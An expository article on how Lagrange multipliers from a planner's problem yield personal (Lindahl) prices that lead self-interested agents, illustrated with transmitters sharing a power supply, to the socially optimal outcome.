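# Personal prices from Lagrange multipliers that lead self-interested agents to the central optimum

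## What the prices are meant to do

In economics and game theory, a personal price is a charge that a particular agent pays per unit of some action, and two agents may face different prices for the same action. When people, firms or machines affect one another and draw on the same limited resource, each can do what is best for itself and the group can still end up with less than it might have had. A planner who knew everyone's interests could calculate the best set of actions for the group. That calculation also yields numbers called Lagrange multipliers, which put a value on each limit the planner faces. Economists and engineers use these numbers to set prices under which each self-interested agent wants to do its part of what the planner would have chosen.

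### Two transmitters and one power supply

Two radio transmitters share a power supply of 9 units and broadcast on the same frequencies. Write a_1 and a_2 for the power each one uses, and measure everything in money. Transmitter 1 earns 10a_1 − a_1²/2 from its own signal, but transmitter 2's signal reaches its receiver as noise and costs it 2 per unit of a_2. Transmitter 2 earns 8a_2 − a_2²/2 and loses 1 per unit of a_1. (These are toy numbers.)

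The transmitters' actions are coupled through their utilities, because each one's power lowers the other's earnings, an effect economists call an externality. They are also coupled through the shared constraint a_1 + a_2 ≤ 9, because power used by one is unavailable to the other. Either coupling could exist without the other. Transmitters with separate power supplies would still interfere with each other, and transmitters on different frequencies could still compete for one battery.

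If the supply were unlimited, transmitter 1 would raise its power to 10, because its next unit is worth 10 − a_1 to it. By the same reasoning, transmitter 2 would go up to 8. A planner maximizing the sum of the two utilities would also count the noise each causes the other, and would stop at 9 and 6. When the supply is limited to 9, selfish choice can lead to many different splits. At any split that uses the whole supply, from 9 and 0 to 1 and 8, neither transmitter can do better for itself while the other keeps its share. Which split they reach depends on the order in which they take power. Total utility over these splits ranges from 24.5, at 1 and 8, to 49.5, at 6 and 3, which is the split the planner picks.

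Suppose transmitter 1 pays 4 per unit of its own power and transmitter 2 pays 5. Transmitter 1 adds power until its earnings from the next unit, 10 − a_1, fall to 4, which happens at a_1 = 6. Transmitter 2 stops at 3. Neither needs to know the other's earnings or the size of the supply. The next section covers where these prices come from.

Engineers meet this problem with many more transmitters. In the algorithm of *Power Control for Sum Rate Maximization on Interference Channels Under Sum* (2014), each transmitter first sends the others figures on how strongly their signals interfere. The transmitters then adjust their power, along with a multiplier on the total, until the total is within a small tolerance of the limit. Interference is also often lopsided. *Local public good provisioning in networks* (Sharma and Teneketzis, 2012) describes a base station that serves phones at different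 distances. The signal for a distant phone is strong enough to disturb nearby phones, while the signal for a nearby phone fades to almost nothing before it reaches the distant one. A single charge for everybody would fit this pattern poorly.

Externalities can also be beneficial. Sharma and Teneketzis give the example of a car maker's advertisement that runs next to those of a local dealer and a local mechanic, both of whom gain each time it is shown. The price l_ij, which agent i pays per unit of agent j's action, can therefore be positive or negative. The dealer would face a positive price on the car maker's advertisement. A transmitter that suffers from another's noise would face a negative price on the other's power, so it would be compensated.

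### The planner's problem

In general there are n agents, and agent i chooses an action a_i. The list of all their choices, a = (a_1, ..., a_n), is the action profile, and agent i's utility u_i(a) may depend on the whole of it. The planner's problem is to

maximise u_1(a) + ... + u_n(a) subject to g(a) ≤ 0.

The function g describes the shared constraint, which for the transmitters is g(a) = a_1 + a_2 − 9. Some papers write the same limit as h(a) ≥ 0, with h = −g. The profile that solves the problem is the central optimum, here (6, 3).

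The theory is strongest when every u_i is concave and g is convex. A utility is concave if the value of a blend of two profiles is never below the same blend of their values. For a single action, this means that each further unit adds no more than the one before it. A convex g (equivalently, a concave h) guarantees that a blend of two permitted profiles is also permitted. Together, these conditions ensure that if no small permitted change raises the total, no large one does either. Real radio links only come close to meeting these conditions. Sharma and Teneketzis assume concave utilities but describe the measure of reception in their phone example as only close to concave. *Globally Optimal Distributed Power Control for Nonconcave Utility Maximization* (2011) starts from nonconcave utilities, and its basic algorithm relies on extensive message passing among the users.

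Agents care about money as well as actions. With quasi-linear utility, an agent that pays t_i ends up with u_i(a) − t_i, so a payment from one agent to another transfers utility one for one. This is why it makes sense to add up different agents' utilities, and it lets the planner leave payments out of the calculation. In the model of Sharma and Teneketzis, the taxes sum to zero across all users, so total utility depends only on the action profile. Quasi-linearity becomes less accurate as payments grow large relative to what the agents own, since a given sum then matters more to a poor agent than to a rich one.

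An agent's best response is its best choice given the prices it faces and, in a game, the other agents' actions. The agent is a price-taker if it treats those prices as unaffected by anything it does or says. Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, counted this "parametric role" of prices among the key points in the definition of a competitive market. Transmitter 1 is a price-taker when it treats its price of 4 as fixed and chooses a power of 6. If it suspected that asking for less power today would lower its price tomorrow, it might ask for less. That difficulty needs its own section.

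A planner rarely has the necessary knowledge. In the phone network, only the phone itself can measure the noise at its receiver and the strength of the signal it gets, and a selfish owner may prefer to keep both figures private. Nobody can then compute the central optimum directly.

### Lagrange multipliers and the KKT conditions

The link between limits and prices is easiest to see when one agent maximises 10a − a²/2 subject to a single limit, a ≤ 6. Without the limit, the agent would choose a = 10, where the marginal value is zero. At the limit of 6, the marginal value is still 4. This 4 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, written mu, and it is the rate at which the best attainable total rises as the limit is relaxed. Raising the limit from 6 to 6.1 raises that total from 42 to 42.395, a gain of just under 4 per unit.

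The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, KKT for short, are the equations and inequalities that link an optimum to its multipliers. In this problem there are four of them:

- The action is feasible: a ≤ 6.
- The multiplier is not negative: mu ≥ 0. Extra room can never hurt, since the agent may leave it empty.
- The multiplier is zero if the constraint is slack: mu(6 − a) = 0.
- The gradients balance: 10 − a = mu. The value of the next unit equals the price of the room it takes up.

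Setting mu = 0 in the last condition gives a = 10, which violates the first. The limit must therefore bind, so a = 6 and mu = 4. If the limit were 12, the agent would choose a = 10 on its own, and mu would be zero because the limit would not bind.

The Lagrangian Sufficiency Theorem, proved in the textbook appendix *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, explains why a price of 4 can replace the limit. Adding 4(6 − a) to the objective gives 10a − a²/2 + 4(6 − a), whose maximum over every a, permitted or not, is 42, at a = 6. For any permitted a the added term is zero or more, so the true value 10a − a²/2 is at most 42. It equals 42 at a = 6, so 6 is the best permitted action. A price-taker who pays 4 per unit maximises 10a − a²/2 − 4a, which is the expression with the added term less the constant 24, and so also chooses 6. At a price of 3 it would take 7, and at a price of 5 it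 would take 5.

The appendix compares the multiplier to a knob that one turns until demand fits the limit. *New Algorithms for Maximizing Cellular Wireless Network Energy Efficiency* (2016) uses a multiplier in nearly the same way to limit the total power of each sector, the area that one antenna covers. As the multiplier rises, the sector's total power falls. The algorithm starts from a lower bound of zero, doubles the upper bound until total power drops below the limit, and then repeatedly halves the interval between the two. The formula that contains this multiplier also includes separate interference prices, which cut the power of transmissions that disturb users in neighbouring cells, so each of the two couplings in the transmitter example has its own term.

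With several agents, the sum of each action's marginal effects on all the agents must equal mu times the amount by which one more unit of that action uses up the limit. At the transmitters' optimum, one more unit of a_1 brings transmitter 1 a gain of 4 and transmitter 2 a loss of 1, a net gain of 3. One more unit of a_2 brings a gain of 5 and a loss of 2, also a net gain of 3, so mu is 3 for both. Personal prices come from dividing this equation among the agents.

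### From tax shares to network prices

In *Just Taxation* (1919, English translation 1958), the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl asked how a community should share the cost of services that everyone enjoys at once. He began with two groups of taxpayers, one fairly well-to-do and one fairly poor. Everyone within a group pays the same price, and the problem is how high the two prices should be relative to each other. Suppose that a unit of the service costs 10, that the richer group values the x-th unit at 12 − x and that the poorer group values it at 6 − x. If each group pays 5 per unit, the richer group asks for 7 units and the poorer group for 1. If the richer group pays 8 and the poorer group pays 2, both ask for 4 units and the payments cover the cost. When prices lead every agent, choosing freely, to ask for the same thing, the result is now called a Lindahl equilibrium.

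Paul Samuelson gave the optimum its modern form in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). For a good that everyone consumes together, one adds up what the next unit is worth to each person and compares the sum with its cost, as with the 8 and the 2 above. The essay *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) reprints a passage in which Samuelson argues that "no decentralized pricing system" could set the optimal level, because each person gains from sending "false signals" of low interest. In Lindahl's example, either group could hope for a smaller bill by understating its wants. According to Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson held that the solution exists and that the problem is finding it. He considered training people to report their values honestly, but saw that they would have good reason not to comply.

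Arrow extended the argument from public services to externalities in general. In his model n people consume m commodities, and each person's utility may depend on what all the others consume. He treated one person's consumption of one commodity as n separate goods, one for each person it might affect, and gave each of these n²m goods its own price. The ordinary theory of competitive markets then applies, including its proof of efficiency. At an efficient outcome, the prices that all n people pay for one person's consumption of a commodity add up to the price of the commodity itself. The same equations therefore cover both limited stocks and the effects people have on each other. Arrow recognized that these markets might never open, because nobody can supply clean air to one resident of a city and withhold it from the next, and because each market has exactly one buyer and one seller.

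In 1998 Frank Kelly, Aman Maulloo and David Tan used multipliers as prices for capacity in data networks, where users affect one another only by filling the same links. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* works through the case of one link, where a single price for all users is enough. User i values a data rate x_i at w_i log x_i, where the weight w_i varies by user, and the rates must add up to the capacity b. The multiplier is the sum of the weights divided by b. A user who takes it as a price chooses a rate of w_i divided by that price, and so spends exactly w_i. The rates then fill the link.

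A common price does not lead the two transmitters to the optimum. The common price that just uses up their supply is 4.5. At that price they take 5.5 and 3.5 units, and total utility is 49.25 instead of the optimal 49.5. The loss is small with these numbers, but it grows with the difference between the harm each transmitter does to the other. Which prices would recover it, and under what conditions do they work reliably?

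## Deriving the prices step by step

At the two transmitters' optimum, their marginal gains of 4 and 5 from their own power served as prices. Their marginal losses from noise are also prices, with l_12 = −2 for transmitter 1 and l_21 = −1 for transmitter 2. In general, the personal price l_ij is the rate at which agent i's utility changes as agent j's action increases, measured at the central optimum.

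Sharma and Teneketzis prove in Theorem 2(a), through Claim 5, that agents who take such prices as given want the central optimum. They write down the planner's KKT conditions, read the prices off them, and check that each agent's own KKT conditions then hold at the same profile. Their model limits each user's own action but not the users' combined actions. A shared constraint adds one term to the argument, the multiplier mu.

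### The planner's conditions

Let a third transmitter join the other two, with new numbers throughout. Each one now loses a quarter of the square of every other transmitter's power, so each further unit of noise does more harm than the last:

u_1 = 12a_1 − a_1²/2 − a_2²/4 − a_3²/4

u_2 = 10a_2 − a_2²/2 − a_1²/4 − a_3²/4

u_3 = 8a_3 − a_3²/2 − a_1²/4 − a_2²/4

The supply is still 9 units, so a_1 + a_2 + a_3 ≤ 9. With no prices and no limit, the three agents would choose power levels of 12, 10 and 8.

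The planner adds up the utilities. Agent 1's power costs each of the other two a_1²/4, which makes a_1²/2 in all, and agent 1's own earnings contain another −a_1²/2. The same happens with the other two actions, and the total becomes

(12a_1 − a_1²) + (10a_2 − a_2²) + (8a_3 − a_3²).

Differentiating with respect to each action gives the planner's gradient conditions:

12 − 2a_1 = mu, 10 − 2a_2 = mu, 8 − 2a_3 = mu.

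The remaining KKT conditions determine mu. Setting mu = 0 gives powers of 6, 5 and 4, which add up to 15 and exceed the limit of 9, so the limit must bind. For any mu, the conditions give a_1 = 6 − mu/2, a_2 = 5 − mu/2 and a_3 = 4 − mu/2. These add up to 15 − 3mu/2, which equals 9 when mu = 4. The central optimum is therefore (4, 3, 2), and the total is 32 + 21 + 12 = 65. No other permitted profile gives a higher total, because the total is concave and the limit is linear.

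The multiplier again measures the rate at which the total rises as supply grows. If the supply grew from 9 to 9.1 units, each transmitter would get an extra thirtieth of a unit and the total would rise to about 65.397, a gain of just under 4 per unit of added supply.

With n agents and a general shared constraint g(a) ≤ 0, the gradient condition for action j is

∂u_1/∂a_j + ∂u_2/∂a_j + ... + ∂u_n/∂a_j = mu · ∂g/∂a_j.

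∂u_i/∂a_j is the rate at which u_i changes when a_j rises and all other actions stay fixed. In the example, each unit of power uses one unit of supply, so the right side is mu.

### Dividing each condition among the agents

The planner's condition for a_1, with each agent's effect kept apart, reads

(12 − a_1) − a_1/2 − a_1/2 = mu.

At the optimum this is 8 − 2 − 2 = 4. One more unit of agent 1's power is worth 8 to agent 1 and −2 to each of the others. The planner needs only the sum, but the personal prices are the separate terms. Repeating this for the other two actions gives nine prices.

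| | per unit of a_1 | per unit of a_2 | per unit of a_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 pays | 8 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Agent 2 pays | −2 | 7 | −1 |
| Agent 3 pays | −2 | −1.5 | 6 |
| Column sum | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the top row, agent 1 pays 8 for each unit of its own power. It receives 1.5 for each unit agent 2 uses and 1 for each unit agent 3 uses. Each column sums to mu because it is one of the planner's gradient conditions.

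Each column shows what makes up an agent's own price. Agent 1's price of 8 consists of 4 for the supply it uses up and 2 for the harm to each of its two neighbours. In *When Do Markets Work?*, Li, Zenou and Zhou (2026) build this relation into their definition of personal prices for an economy in which consumers trade fixed stocks of goods and affect one another through what they consume. They call prices compatible if each consumer's price for its own consumption of a good equals the market price of that good minus everything that others pay for this consumption. Here the resource price of 4 is the market price and each neighbour "pays" −2, so agent 1's own price is again 4 + 2 + 2 = 8.

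The subtraction works in the other direction when the externality is beneficial. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, each unit of a good that consumer 2 uses is worth as much to consumer 1 as 0.4 of a unit of its own. If the market price is p, their formula has consumer 1 pay 0.4p for each unit that consumer 2 uses, and consumer 2 pay the remaining 0.6p. Consumer 1 pays the full p for its own units because nobody else benefits from them.

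The consumers in this model spend limited budgets, so utility is not measured in money and the planner has to weight each consumer's utility. Apart from those weights, the planner's condition is the same. All the marginal effects of one consumer's consumption of a good add up to the multiplier on the stock of that good.

Actions can use the shared resource at different rates. Suppose each unit of agent 3's power uses two units of the supply and the supply is 13, so the limit is a_1 + a_2 + 2a_3 ≤ 13. The optimum is then (5, 4, 2) with mu = 2. The columns for a_1 and a_2 each add up to 2, and the column for a_3 adds up to 4, because each unit of agent 3's action uses twice as much of the supply.

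With several shared limits, each has its own multiplier, and the right side of the planner's condition becomes a sum. *A General Mechanism Design Methodology for Social Utility Maximization with Linear Constraints* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2018) applies this to internet traffic, where each agent sends data along a fixed route through several links with limited capacity. At the optimum, an agent's marginal value for its data rate equals the sum of the multipliers of the links on its route, each weighted by how much of that link's capacity a unit of the agent's data uses. Agents in this model affect one another only through capacity, so each agent's price reflects only the scarcity of capacity.

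When there is no shared constraint, or the constraint does not bind, every column sums to zero, so the charge on the agent that causes the noise equals the total compensation to the agents that hear it. If the three transmitters had unlimited power, the optimum would be (6, 5, 4). For each unit of its own power, agent 1 would pay 6 and the other two would receive 3 each.

All the columns in Sharma and Teneketzis's problem are like this, because it has no shared limit. In their three-user example, user i gains a_i^α from its own action and loses a_j^β from each other user's action, where α is between 0 and 1 and β is greater than 1. If α is 1/2 and β is 2 for every user, the optimal action is 1/4 for each user. Each user then pays 1 per unit of its own action and receives 0.5 per unit of each other user's action, so each column adds up to 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

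### What each agent wants at these prices

It remains to check that each agent, left to choose for itself at its own prices, picks (4, 3, 2). Imagine asking agent 1 how much of every action it would like, including the two actions that it does not control. It maximises

u_1 − 8a_1 + 1.5a_2 + a_3.

This separates into three pieces, one for each action. The first, 4a_1 − a_1²/2, is largest at a_1 = 4. The second, 1.5a_2 − a_2²/4, is largest at a_2 = 3. The third, a_3 − a_3²/4, is largest at a_3 = 2.

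The answer for a_2 is the least familiar, because a transmitter that dislikes noise would normally ask its neighbour for silence. But agent 1 receives 1.5 in compensation per unit of noise, and the first units do little harm, so it gains by accepting them. The marginal harm is a_2/2, which reaches 1.5 at 3 units. If agent 2 used only 2 units, agent 1 would lose 1.5 in compensation and avoid only 1.25 in harm.

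Agent 2 receives 2 per unit of a_1, pays 7 per unit of a_2 and receives 1 per unit of a_3. Its marginal value for its own power, 10 − a_2, falls to 7 at 3 units, so it wants 3 units. By the same reasoning as before, it asks for 4 units from agent 1 and 2 from agent 3. Agent 3 pays 6 per unit for its own power and wants 2 units, and it asks for 4 from agent 1 and 3 from agent 2. All three agents therefore ask for the same profile, (4, 3, 2), which makes this a Lindahl equilibrium.

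As with the two transmitters, none of these agents had to keep the total within the limit, because their own-power prices include the price of supply. Some definitions of Lindahl equilibrium instead have agents observe certain limits themselves. In *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025), which deals with public projects whose funding may be capped, each agent has a fixed budget, pays non-negative prices and compares only affordable allocations that respect the caps.

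The general argument takes two lines. By construction, l_ij equals ∂u_i/∂a_j at the central optimum, which I will write a*. So at a* the gain to agent i from a little more of any action exactly equals its price, and agent i's first-order conditions hold. That only shows that small changes bring no first-order gain. Concavity rules out large ones, because the graph of a concave function never rises above its tangent plane:

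u_i(a) ≤ u_i(a*) + l_i1(a_1 − a*_1) + ... + l_in(a_n − a*_n) for every profile a.

Moving the price terms to the side where they belong gives

u_i(a) − (l_i1 a_1 + ... + l_in a_n) ≤ u_i(a*) − (l_i1 a*_1 + ... + l_in a*_n).

The left side is what agent i has left after paying for any profile a, and the right side is what it has left at a*, so it cannot do better than a*. For example, if agent 1 raised its own power from 4 to 5, it would earn 7.5 more but pay 8 more.

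The inequality allows ties. When transmitter 1 in the two-agent example loses exactly 2 for every unit of transmitter 2's power and receives exactly 2 in compensation, it is equally well off whatever power transmitter 2 uses. The optimum is then one of its infinitely many best choices. Sharma and Teneketzis state Theorem 2(a) with an equals sign, as if each user had only one best choice, but their Claim 5 proves only that the optimum is one of each user's best choices. Ties also arise in their advertising example, where every advertiser's utility is linear in the number of times each group of advertisements appears. At prices equal to marginal effects, an advertiser is indifferent to how often the groups led by other advertisers appear. The squared noise terms in the three-transmitter example remove such ties, so each agent has a single best choice.

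Besides concavity, the derivation assumes that the planner's optimum satisfies the KKT conditions, which can fail for some awkwardly shaped constraints, and that every agent is a price-taker. The derivation also gives agents prices on actions they do not control. In practice, agent 1 sets only a_1, and charging each agent only for its own action is often enough.

### Limits that belong to one agent

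Sharma and Teneketzis allow each user a private limit on its own action, which nobody else knows. They describe it with a convex function f_i, so that user i can choose a_i exactly when f_i(a_i) ≤ 0. This limit has a multiplier of its own, lambda_i, and the planner's condition for action j gains a term:

∂u_1/∂a_j + ... + ∂u_n/∂a_j = mu · ∂g/∂a_j + lambda_j · ∂f_j/∂a_j.

In their version there is no mu. They then subtract the new term from user j's price on its own action and leave every other price alone:

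l_jj = ∂u_j/∂a_j − lambda_j · ∂f_j/∂a_j.

Suppose agent 1's equipment cannot handle more than 3 units of power. The planner gives the freed supply to the other two, and the optimum becomes (3, 3.5, 2.5), with a total of 63.5 and mu = 3. The next unit would be worth 9 to agent 1 and make each of the others 1.5 worse off, a net gain of 6. Subtracting mu leaves 3, which is the multiplier on the equipment limit. Agent 1's own price is therefore 9 − 3 = 6, and the column still adds up to mu, since 6 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 3.

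At a price of 6, agent 1 would like 6 units, but its equipment limits it to 3, so the price does not need to be high enough to reduce its demand to 3. A price of 9 would also lead agent 1 to choose 3, but the column would then add up to 6, and agent 1 would be paying for the scarcity of its own equipment. In a problem without a shared constraint, including that scarcity in the price would break the zero column sums that Sharma and Teneketzis use to balance the taxes.

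The prices that agents 2 and 3 face on a_1 do not include the multiplier lambda_1. In Claim 5, each user must choose its own action from its permitted set but may request any value of the others' actions. Agent 1's equipment limit therefore doesn't stop agent 2 from requesting 4 units of a_1. Agent 2's compensation of 1.5 per unit must by itself make 3 units its preferred amount. It does, because the marginal harm to agent 2 from a_1 is 1.5 at 3 units.

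### Personal prices as multipliers

The multiplier mu is the value of a little more supply. The prices l_ij, introduced above as marginal effects, are also multipliers, on constraints that the usual form of the planner's problem leaves out.

Give every agent a local copy of each action. The copy x_12 is the amount of agent 2's power that agent 1 would like, and agent 1's utility depends on x_11, x_12 and x_13 instead of the actual actions. The planner now chooses nine copies and three actual actions. It maximises

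u_1(x_11, x_12, x_13) + u_2(x_21, x_22, x_23) + u_3(x_31, x_32, x_33)

subject to a_1 + a_2 + a_3 ≤ 9 and the nine equations x_ij = a_j. These equations force everyone's wishes to agree with what actually happens, so the optimum is the same as before.

Now put the multiplier l_ij on the equation x_ij = a_j, and mu on the supply. After collecting terms, the Lagrangian is the sum of these parts:

- for each agent i, u_i(x_i1, x_i2, x_i3) − l_i1 x_i1 − l_i2 x_i2 − l_i3 x_i3
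- for each action j, (l_1j + l_2j + l_3j − mu) a_j
- the constant 9mu.

Agent i's part of the Lagrangian is the problem that agent i solves when it faces personal prices, and it contains no other agent's copies. Setting its derivatives to zero gives l_ij = ∂u_i/∂x_ij, the rule that prices are marginal effects. The parts for the actual actions give the column rule. If the prices in column j added up to more than mu, the Lagrangian could grow without limit as a_j rose, and if they added up to less, it could do so as a_j fell, so each column must sum to mu. At the prices in the table, the three agents' parts are 11.25, 9.5 and 8.25, the parts for the actions are zero, and the constant is 36. The sum is 65, the planner's best total.

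In this form, the supply multiplier mu is the price of something scarce, while the personal price l_ij is the price of disagreement between what agent i wants agent j to do and what agent j does. To see what l_12 = −1.5 measures, suppose a shield blocked 0.1 units of agent 2's noise at agent 1's receiver, so that agent 1 experienced 2.9 units while agent 2 still sent 3. Agent 1's utility would rise by 0.1475, which is close to 0.1 times 1.5.

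Engineers often split problems this way to share one large calculation among several computers, and the agents need not be selfish. *Distributed Optimization for Smart Cyber-Physical Networks* (2019) begins with two agents who must agree on one decision, each knowing only its own costs. It gives each agent a copy of the decision, requires the copies to be equal, and uses the multiplier on that requirement to split the problem in two. Because there is only one equation, the same multiplier appears in both agents' problems, with opposite signs. The two transmitters with unlimited supply fit this pattern. At the optimum of 9 and 6, transmitter 1 pays 1 per unit of its own power and transmitter 2 receives 1.

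With many agents, most copies may be unnecessary. In *Distributed Model Predictive Consensus via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (2012), each agent keeps copies only of its own and its neighbours' variables, over its whole planning period. Similarly, the personal price l_ij can be left out whenever agent j's action does not affect agent i, because it is then zero.

A shared limit can also be split by copying variables. For a limit that involves two agents' variables, *Efficient Network Sharing with Asymmetric Constraint Information* (2019) introduces auxiliary variables, requires them to be equal, and gives each agent its own version of the limit to satisfy. The prices are then on the copied variables, whereas in the three-transmitter problem mu is the price on the limit itself and no agent has to check it.

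A planner may prefer to price only some of the couplings. Palomar (2020), in *Alternative Decompositions for Distributed Maximization of Network Utility*, considers a problem with both a shared limit and a variable that affects everybody. The coordinator can fix the common variable, price the limit, and then adjust the variable step by step. The other approach, to which personal prices belong, replaces the common variable with copies and also uses prices to make the copies agree.

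Sinha and Anastasopoulos also use copies, and their way of writing the agreement explains why personal prices can be negative even though the multiplier on a limit cannot. They treat a public good x, which all N agents use at once, as N copies with x_1 = x_2 = ... = x_N. They note that this is the same as a circle of inequalities, x_1 ≥ x_2 ≥ ... ≥ x_N ≥ x_1, each with a multiplier that is zero or more. Every copy appears in two of the inequalities, once on each side, so an agent's price for agreement is the difference between two neighbouring multipliers, which can be negative.

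In the example, the three copies of agent 1's power would satisfy x_11 ≥ x_21 ≥ x_31 ≥ x_11, with multipliers of 0, 2 and 4. Agent 2's price is 0 − 2 = −2, and agent 3's is 2 − 4 = −2. Agent 1 pays 4 − 0 = 4 plus the 4 for supply, or 8 in total. The differences around a circle always add up to zero, so the prices in the column sum to mu. Sharma and Teneketzis use the same kind of difference to set prices in their message game.

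### From agreement back to the optimum

The derivation started from the central optimum and found prices for it. In practice the useful direction is often the reverse. Somebody has found prices at which all the agents agree, perhaps by trial and error, and wants to know whether the profile they agree on is the best one. It is, if four conditions hold for the profile a*, the prices l_ij and the number mu ≥ 0:

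- The profile a* respects the shared limit.
- Either a* uses up the whole limit or mu is zero.
- Each column of prices adds up to mu.
- Each agent, free to name any profile at its own prices, can do no better than a*.

To prove this, take any other profile a that respects the limit. The last condition tells us that every agent i could have asked for a and did no better by it:

u_i(a*) − (l_i1 a*_1 + ... + l_in a*_n) ≥ u_i(a) − (l_i1 a_1 + ... + l_in a_n).

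Add these inequalities over all the agents. Each action j then has a price equal to its column sum, which is mu, and after rearrangement

total utility at a* − total utility at a ≥ mu × (sum of the actions in a* − sum of the actions in a).

If mu is zero, the right side is zero. If mu is positive, a* uses the whole limit and a cannot use more, so the right side is at least zero. Either way, the total for a* is at least as high as the total for a.

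In the example, the right side is 4 times the supply that a leaves unused. The profile (4, 3, 1) leaves one unit unused, so its total can be at most 65 − 4 = 61, and it is 60. The profile (5, 3, 1) uses the whole supply, so the inequality shows only that its total is at most the optimum of 65, and it is 63.

If the linear limit has unequal weights, the only change is that column j sums to mu times the weight on a_j. For a general convex constraint, column j sums to mu · ∂g/∂a_j, and the same conclusion follows after one more step, which uses the fact that a convex function never falls below its tangent plane. The conclusion also holds with private limits, since every permitted profile satisfies them and so each agent could have named it.

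The column condition separates the optimum from other profiles on which the agents might agree. With concave utilities, prices set to the marginal effects at almost any profile will lead every agent to ask for that profile. At (3, 3, 3), for instance, agent 1's prices are 9, −1.5 and −1.5, and the prices for agents 2 and 3 are set in the same way. All three agents ask for (3, 3, 3), which uses exactly 9 units, but total utility is only 63, and the columns add up to 6, 4 and 2. Because agent 1's column has a larger sum than agent 3's, moving 0.1 units from agent 3 to agent 1 improves the profile. It raises total utility by 0.38, close to 0.1 times the gap between 6 and 2.

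The condition on unused supply is also needed. Suppose the supply were 20 units but the prices in the table stayed the same. Every agent would still ask for (4, 3, 2), which is permitted, and every column would still add up to the same positive number, mu. But 11 units would go unused, and the planner could reach 77 by choosing (6, 5, 4). The condition rules out these prices because it requires mu to be zero when the supply limit does not bind.

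The proof only compared each agent's best choice with its alternatives, so it did not need the utilities to be concave or even differentiable. Sharma and Teneketzis prove their own version of this direction in Claim 4 by adding up the users' KKT conditions for each action. The prices cancel because the columns add up to zero, which leaves the planner's KKT conditions. Their proof needs concavity to conclude that these conditions identify a best profile.

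The two directions match two results that Arrow states for ordinary markets. The first is that a competitive equilibrium is efficient if markets exist for everything people care about. The second is that any efficient allocation can be reached through a competitive equilibrium after a suitable redistribution of resources. Only the second assumes that preferences and production are convex, meaning that blends of two options are at least as good or as feasible. Li and colleagues find the same pair for their economy with personal prices. The Lindahl equilibrium they derive is efficient, and any efficient allocation in which everyone consumes some of every good can be a Lindahl equilibrium if the initial stocks are right. In all these results, efficient means that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, because utility that is not in money cannot simply be added up.

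The converse is most useful when utilities are not concave and solving the KKT conditions does little to establish optimality. Suppose that agent 1 incurs a start-up cost of 5 if it transmits at all. Its utility is no longer concave, because it drops suddenly as a_1 leaves zero. The planner would normally have to compare the best profile in which agent 1 transmits with the best one in which it stays silent. At the prices in the table, agent 1 gains 8 from its own power before the start-up cost and 3 after it, so it still asks for 4 units. The other agents' problems have not changed. All four conditions hold, so (4, 3, 2) is optimal, with a total of 60. The planner doesn't need to check the silent case separately, though doing so would confirm the answer, since the best total without agent 1 is 41.

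With a start-up cost of 10, the planner would still want agent 1 to transmit, because 55 is more than 41. But at a price of 8, agent 1 would lose 2 by transmitting, so it would switch off.

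## Which actions to price

The table for the three transmitters has nine prices, although each transmitter controls only one action. A designer could use all nine and ask each agent which whole profile of actions it would prefer at its prices. The designer could instead keep only each agent's price on its own action and let the agent choose that action. An even simpler scheme would charge everyone the same price per unit of supply.

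| Design | Prices for n agents | What an agent decides | Three transmitters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal prices on every action | up to n² | the whole profile it would like | (4, 3, 2), total 65 |
| Own-action prices | n | its own action | (4, 3, 2), total 65 |
| Common price | one per shared resource | its own action | (5, 3, 1), total 63 |

The n² in the first row is an upper limit, because an agent needs no price on an action that does not affect it. If each of 100 users is affected by its own action and those of four others, there are 500 prices instead of 10,000. Pricing only each user's own action would take 100 prices.

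### One price per agent

Each column of prices adds up to mu, so subtracting what everyone else pays on agent i's action leaves agent i's own price:

p_i = mu − (the sum of l_ki over all the other agents k).

The transmitters' prices on their own power are p = (8, 7, 6), as in the earlier table. As before, the mu term scales with the amount of the resource that one unit of agent i's action uses.

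Agent i now takes the others' actions as given and maximises u_i − p_i a_i over its own action alone. By the earlier argument, it can still do no better than a*_i when the others choose their optimal actions, and the argument now requires u_i to be concave only in a_i. The optimum is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a profile in which everyone's action is a best response to everyone else's. In the three-transmitter example, agent 1 values its next unit of power at 12 − a_1 whatever the others do, so at a price of 8 it always chooses 4, and (4, 3, 2) is the only equilibrium.

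Economists call the part of p_i that covers harm to others a Pigouvian tax, after the English economist Arthur Pigou. It should equal the marginal harm at the optimum. With an unlimited supply, agent 1's optimum is 6 units and the correct tax is 6. Without prices, agent 1 would use 12 units, and its last unit would harm the other two by 6 each. A tax set at that total of 12 would lead agent 1 to use nothing, since its first unit is worth only 12.

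Su and van der Schaar (2010), in *Structural Solutions For Additively Coupled Sum Constrained Games*, derive such prices for users who each spread a limited budget over several dimensions, such as radio power over frequency bands. Each user tells every other user how much its own utility would fall per extra unit of the other's power in a given band. The recipient adds up these figures for each band and treats the sum as the price of its own power there. The prices contain no mu because each user keeps to its own power limit. Total utility in their model need not be concave, so a profile that satisfies the KKT conditions may be only locally best.

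Xie and co-authors treat the case with both kinds of coupling. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency*, consider participants who each choose an amount x_i and bear a cost f_i that may depend on everyone's amounts. Together they must meet a requirement, such as delivering a fixed total. An administrator pays participant i, per unit of x_i,

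π_i = A_i λ − (the sum of ∂f_s/∂x_i over all the other participants s),

where λ is the multiplier on the requirement and A_i is how much a unit of x_i counts towards it. They call this shadow pricing, since "shadow price" is another name for a multiplier. Their formula deals in costs and in money received, so its signs are the reverse of those used here. Setting p_i = −π_i, mu = −λ and l_si = −∂f_s/∂x_i turns it into p_i = A_i mu − (the sum of the l_si), which is the own-action price again. Here mu can be negative, because the requirement is an equality and can force participants to do more than they would like.

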